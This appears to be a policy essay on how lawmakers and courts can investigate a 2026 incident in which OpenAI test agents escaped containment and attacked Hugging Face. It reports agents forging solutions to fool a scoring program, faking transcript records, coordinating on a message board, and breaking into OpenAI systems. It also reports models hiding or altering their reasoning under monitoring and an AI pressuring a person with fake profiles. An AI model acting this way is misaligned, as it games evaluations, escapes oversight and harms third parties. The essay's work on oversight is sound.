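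Promises about future safeguards are also hard for inquirers with limited technical knowledge to assess. The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) reports that OpenAI told Casar it was building automated shutdown. Judging whether the system will work takes technical knowledge, but any inquirer can ask when OpenAI will finish it and whether anyone has rehearsed using it, because these are matters of record.

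Some questions have no answer yet. The first heading in *An Alien Mind*, an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), is "Intellect we don't fully understand". An executive who says under oath that nobody knows why the agents behaved as they did may be telling the truth. It is then useful to ask what the company did while it didn't know. Someone decided to run the test again without understanding the earlier escapes, and that decision may have been reasonable or careless.

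### The METR and Redwood investigation

People with technical training and access to the logs learned things that no letter had uncovered. Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, and one from Redwood Research wrote METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They spent six days at OpenAI's offices between 29 July and 16 August. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000 by their estimate.

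OpenAI chose the period the investigators could examine, from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts they saw dated from 7 July or later. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions about the agents' behaviour, one of which OpenAI had added. The questions did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the damage had spread, or how well the company had investigated it.

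The original plan allowed only two days, and OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts that it had selected with a keyword search. It then invited the researchers back twice, eventually giving them about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the agents' main message board. The researchers learned from the extra material that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage in a project, was the name of an agent that was assigning work to others.

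Casar's letter had asked about a single "AI agent". The researchers found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Many of the agents had been trying to solve impossible tasks. Within hours they worked out how to forge the code that would count as a solution, but they wrongly believed the scoring program would read their transcripts and reject a forgery. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked.

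Redwood researcher Greenblatt (2026) adds in the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that some agents ended their own runs so that others could see how the scoring program responded.

An executive testifying under oath in July would probably have been wrong about the agents' motive, even in good faith, because OpenAI then believed that the agents had been stealing answers. Correcting the mistake required people who could compare the messages with the transcripts.

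### What the investigators could not settle

Three researchers could not read more than a thousand very long transcripts in six days, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. One agent missed a large amount of data when making an early chart, and the researchers did not notice for some time. They saw no sign that the agents were lying but could not rule it out.

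The attacking agents had inserted faked records of commands into more than 7% of the transcripts, as small and fairly obvious experiments. METR found no case of an agent successfully altering a stored transcript afterwards, but could not rule this out, partly because agents had broken into OpenAI's own infrastructure between 13 and 19 July, after the period METR was allowed to study.

OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions except where the report notes it. METR acknowledges that its worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in again affected some decisions about drafting and redactions, but it stands by its findings. An investigator with a legal right of entry would not have had to weigh that concern.

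MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* points out that the investigation did not establish when OpenAI's staff knew that the agents were misbehaving. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, complains that OpenAI's own report contains essentially none of the employees' reasoning. The employees' emails would be better evidence on both points than the agents' transcripts, and a congressional lawyer with a subpoena could read them without any training in AI.

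### Blumenthal's questions about the audit

Senator Richard Blumenthal asked OpenAI about the limits on this investigation in a letter of 9 September (Sen. Blumenthal's office, 2026). He cited a *New York Times* report that OpenAI had dictated the terms and provided data from a single week. He asked whether the company had refused any request from METR and Redwood, and why it had chosen such a short period.

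Blumenthal also cited researchers who had found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website from agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents had apparently used the site to communicate for several weeks. He wanted to know whether METR and Redwood had received data about it.

METR's report answers some of this. It confirms that OpenAI set the dates, but describes the company as forthcoming and says it supplied more data on request. METR's researchers could not run the main model themselves, which Hawley also criticised, though OpenAI said its own researchers had no access to that model either. Blumenthal's best question is therefore why the period ended on 13 July, when the agents were about to compromise OpenAI's own systems, and a senator can ask it without technical advice.

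Blumenthal requested answers by 24 September. OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply.

### Why logs are becoming a weaker guide

An agent's log records its actions, such as the commands it ran and the files it opened. It often also contains reasoning text, sometimes called a chain of thought, which the model writes before it acts. METR used this text to work out why the agents had attacked. That method depends on the text reflecting what drives the model's actions.

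Newer models make this assumption less safe. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety document for a model released in September, includes a chapter on how well people can monitor the model. In one test, Astra followed instructions to alter its visible reasoning nearly four times as often as GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. When OpenAI told Astra that someone was monitoring its reasoning, it sometimes wrote much less. In some simulated attacks, it wrote no reasoning.

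OpenAI says this does not mean that Astra routinely deceives people, and Astra behaved better than Sol in several broader tests. But according to OpenAI's findings, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was even better at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests and showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. Blumenthal asked about another possible cause, changes in Astra's design that may let it do more of its reasoning without writing it down.

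Records of actions should be more reliable than records of reasoning, especially when somebody other than the developer keeps them. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Hugging Face, in its own analysis, counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. Even if an agent had altered OpenAI's logs, that would not have changed Hugging Face's, so investigators could compare the two. OpenAI is also studying ways to monitor activity inside the model, but only specialists could interpret the results.

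When a model gets better at hiding its reasoning, the staff's messages and decisions become more valuable to a lay inquirer. An email about whether to pause a test, for example, remains just as informative.

### How much technical help Congress has

Congress has few people who could examine a developer's technical claims. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* quotes Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, who sees "a dearth of technical talent overall, but especially on the right". Staff come to him saying only that their boss wants to do something on AI. Companies often fill the gap with their own briefings. Several organisations, including Hammond's, run fellowships to train staff. But many of the people who understand frontier models best work for the developers, which pay far more than Congress can.

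Some legislators do have technical training. Jay Obernolte, the sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, is a computer engineer with a graduate degree in AI, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Bill Foster, who signed Casar's letter, is a physicist. A House committee devoted to AI could bring such members together, but some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against it to protect their own jurisdictions, according to a Semafor report cited by Lau and colleagues.

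Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to study scientific questions for both parties, and stopped funding it in 1995. In a 1990 survey of congressional staff, no respondent called the office's work "not useful", according to The New Republic's *It's Time to Bring Back Congress's Nerd Squad*. Members were still citing one of its 1993 reports after the anthrax attacks of 2001.

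Five House members, including Obernolte and Foster, introduced a bill on 29 October to revive Congress's former technology office. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Seeks to Revive Congressional Technology Office* says the office would have to answer a member's request for technical help within 14 days and could borrow outside scientists for up to a year. The old office's full studies often took more than a year, so the 14-day answers would be more useful to a committee preparing for a hearing.

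The bill sets no budget. According to FedScoop's *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway*, supporters most recently asked for $6 million, about what OpenAI and Anthropic together spent on lobbying in 2025. The bill will lapse on 3 January unless Congress passes it first.

### Remedies available without a new law

If a committee gets the documents before it calls witnesses, its lay members benefit most, because they can use the documents to spot vague answers that an expert would recognise without them.

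Engineers are worth questioning as well as executives. METR's team learned a lot from talking to nine OpenAI researchers. But engineers may be more frightened than executives and less able to afford a lawyer, which is another reason to depose them in private.

The committee could borrow specialists from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress and has a science and technology team. An adviser who sat behind the members and passed them follow-up questions might help more than another expert witness.

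Judges can appoint their own experts too, though federal judges rarely do. In 1996 the federal judge handling thousands of suits over silicone breast implants appointed four scientists to review the evidence. They reported in 1998 that the evidence did not show that implants caused the diseases the claimants blamed on them. A similar panel could help a court decide whether a safeguard was adequate in one of the chatbot suits. But it would take time, and the judge would have to find specialists without money or careers at stake in a frontier developer.

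### Government institutes

A government institute can test models directly instead of asking the company about them. Financial Express reports that in simulated hacking tasks run by the UK's AI Security Institute, Astra completed an attack on targets outside its instructions in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A committee could question an OpenAI executive about those figures without knowing how to run the test.

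Expert investigators can have containment problems too, and so cause the kind of incident they are supposed to investigate. According to Casar's letter to Anthropic, AISI disclosed in August that a Claude model had targeted real people and organisations during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests. The model created fake online profiles to pressure a person overseeing an open-source project.

The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is small. *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that Congress advanced a spending package that month allowing up to $10 million for the center. That would pay for AI model use in about 25 investigations like METR's, with nothing left for staff.

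Democratic senator Chris Van Hollen asked Altman in September to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to information about OpenAI's models, according to Boston 25 News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach*. The agencies also need people who can use that information. Hoefer reports that in October three federal agencies published voluntary practices for preparing for and responding to incidents. A lay questioner could ask a developer which of these practices it follows.

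### An accident board

The National Transportation Safety Board investigates airliner crashes in the United States. It can issue subpoenas, employs its own engineers, and publishes its findings. The airline and the manufacturer help with the technical work, but they don't decide which days the board may examine.

No equivalent exists for AI. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the AI policy research centre GovAI, notes that California officials said the Hugging Face incident fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. EU rules did not require an independent investigation of the incident.

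Senator Ed Markey has proposed a five-member Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations. According to ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*, the board could subpoena evidence and would have to publish its findings, but it would not regulate anyone. It would also run an anonymous system for reporting near misses. In November, DiMolfetta's *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (2026) reported support from both parties for such a board.

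Markey's board would mainly investigate major incidents affecting federal civilian systems or critical infrastructure. Hugging Face is neither, so the bill might need wider wording to cover a repeat of the July attack. The president would appoint the members and the Senate would confirm them, according to SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks*. Secure terms of office would matter, because the Trump administration dismissed the members of an earlier Cyber Safety Review Board in January 2025 while they were investigating Chinese hacks of American phone companies. That board also had no subpoena power.

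An accident board could help prevent future accidents without helping victims much. Federal law stops people from using the aviation board's reports in suits for damages, although they can use its investigators' factual findings. The rule encourages companies to cooperate, but it leaves claimants to prove the cause themselves. Congress would have to decide whether an AI board should work the same way. Because so little evidence about AI accidents is public, there is a good case for letting claimants use at least the timeline and the logs.

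### Evaluators inside laboratories

An accident board would begin its investigation after the harm had occurred. The New Republic reports that Anthropic has called for independent evaluators who work inside the companies. These evaluators could see a warning on the day it appeared, check that the company kept the logs, and verify counts that outsiders find hard to check. Congress could later call one of them as a witness who had first-hand knowledge but did not work for the developer.

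Evaluators who get access at the developer's invitation have a reason to be tactful if they want to be invited back, a weakness METR described. Senator Maria Cantwell's framework for regulating frontier AI would instead require developers to give qualified testers and auditors the access they need to investigate serious incidents, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act's requirement for outside audits but has not endorsed the whole bill.

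Evaluators also create a security risk. In August METR (2026) disclosed that someone had stolen an access key for an AI company's models from a computer that a METR researcher used outside METR's systems. METR found no further compromise. But an evaluator with permanent access to unreleased models would be a much more attractive target, so Congress would need to set security rules for evaluators as well as for developers.

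### A line of questioning about the July restart

Suppose that a committee in 2027 deposes the OpenAI manager who approved the restart of testing on 7 July. It already has the alerts, the on-call staff's messages and any written approval. A questioner with no technical training could ask:

1. On what date did you first learn that agents under test had reached the internet?
2. Who told you, and did they put it in writing?
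3. Who had the authority to stop the test, and did anyone ask that person to stop it?
4. Before testing resumed on 7 July, who checked that the agents could no longer get out?
5. What did that person do to check, and where is the result?
6. If the agents got out again, who was supposed to notice, and how quickly?
7. When did you learn that they had got out again?
8. How many other times in the past year has an agent reached the internet without permission? How many test runs did you search to get that number, and how many have you not searched?
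9. What does the company still not know about this incident, and who is trying to find out?

The questioner can compare the first answer with a short list of dates. Casar's follow-up letter says that agents first crossed OpenAI's internet boundary on 26 May and that its security systems flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and 5 July. If the manager says they first heard of the problem on 19 July, the questioner can ask who received the earlier alerts and why that person didn't pass them on.

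The manager might answer the fourth question by saying that the security team had closed all the known escape routes. The questioner should keep to the question, which was who checked, and not discuss the routes. If the manager names an engineer who spent two hours trying to get out and recorded the result, the committee can ask for the record and question the engineer the next day. If nobody checked, the committee has learned something that would matter in a negligence suit without needing an explanation of how the agents escaped.

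The sixth question shifts the argument from whether the monitoring was adequate to who was responsible for it. The agents were back on the internet within a day of the restart, and OpenAI began its inquiry 11 days later. A manager who says the monitoring was good would have to explain the delay.

Some witnesses will answer "I don't recall", and some of them will be telling the truth. If a manager can't remember who had the authority to stop a test in July, the questioner can ask who has that authority now.
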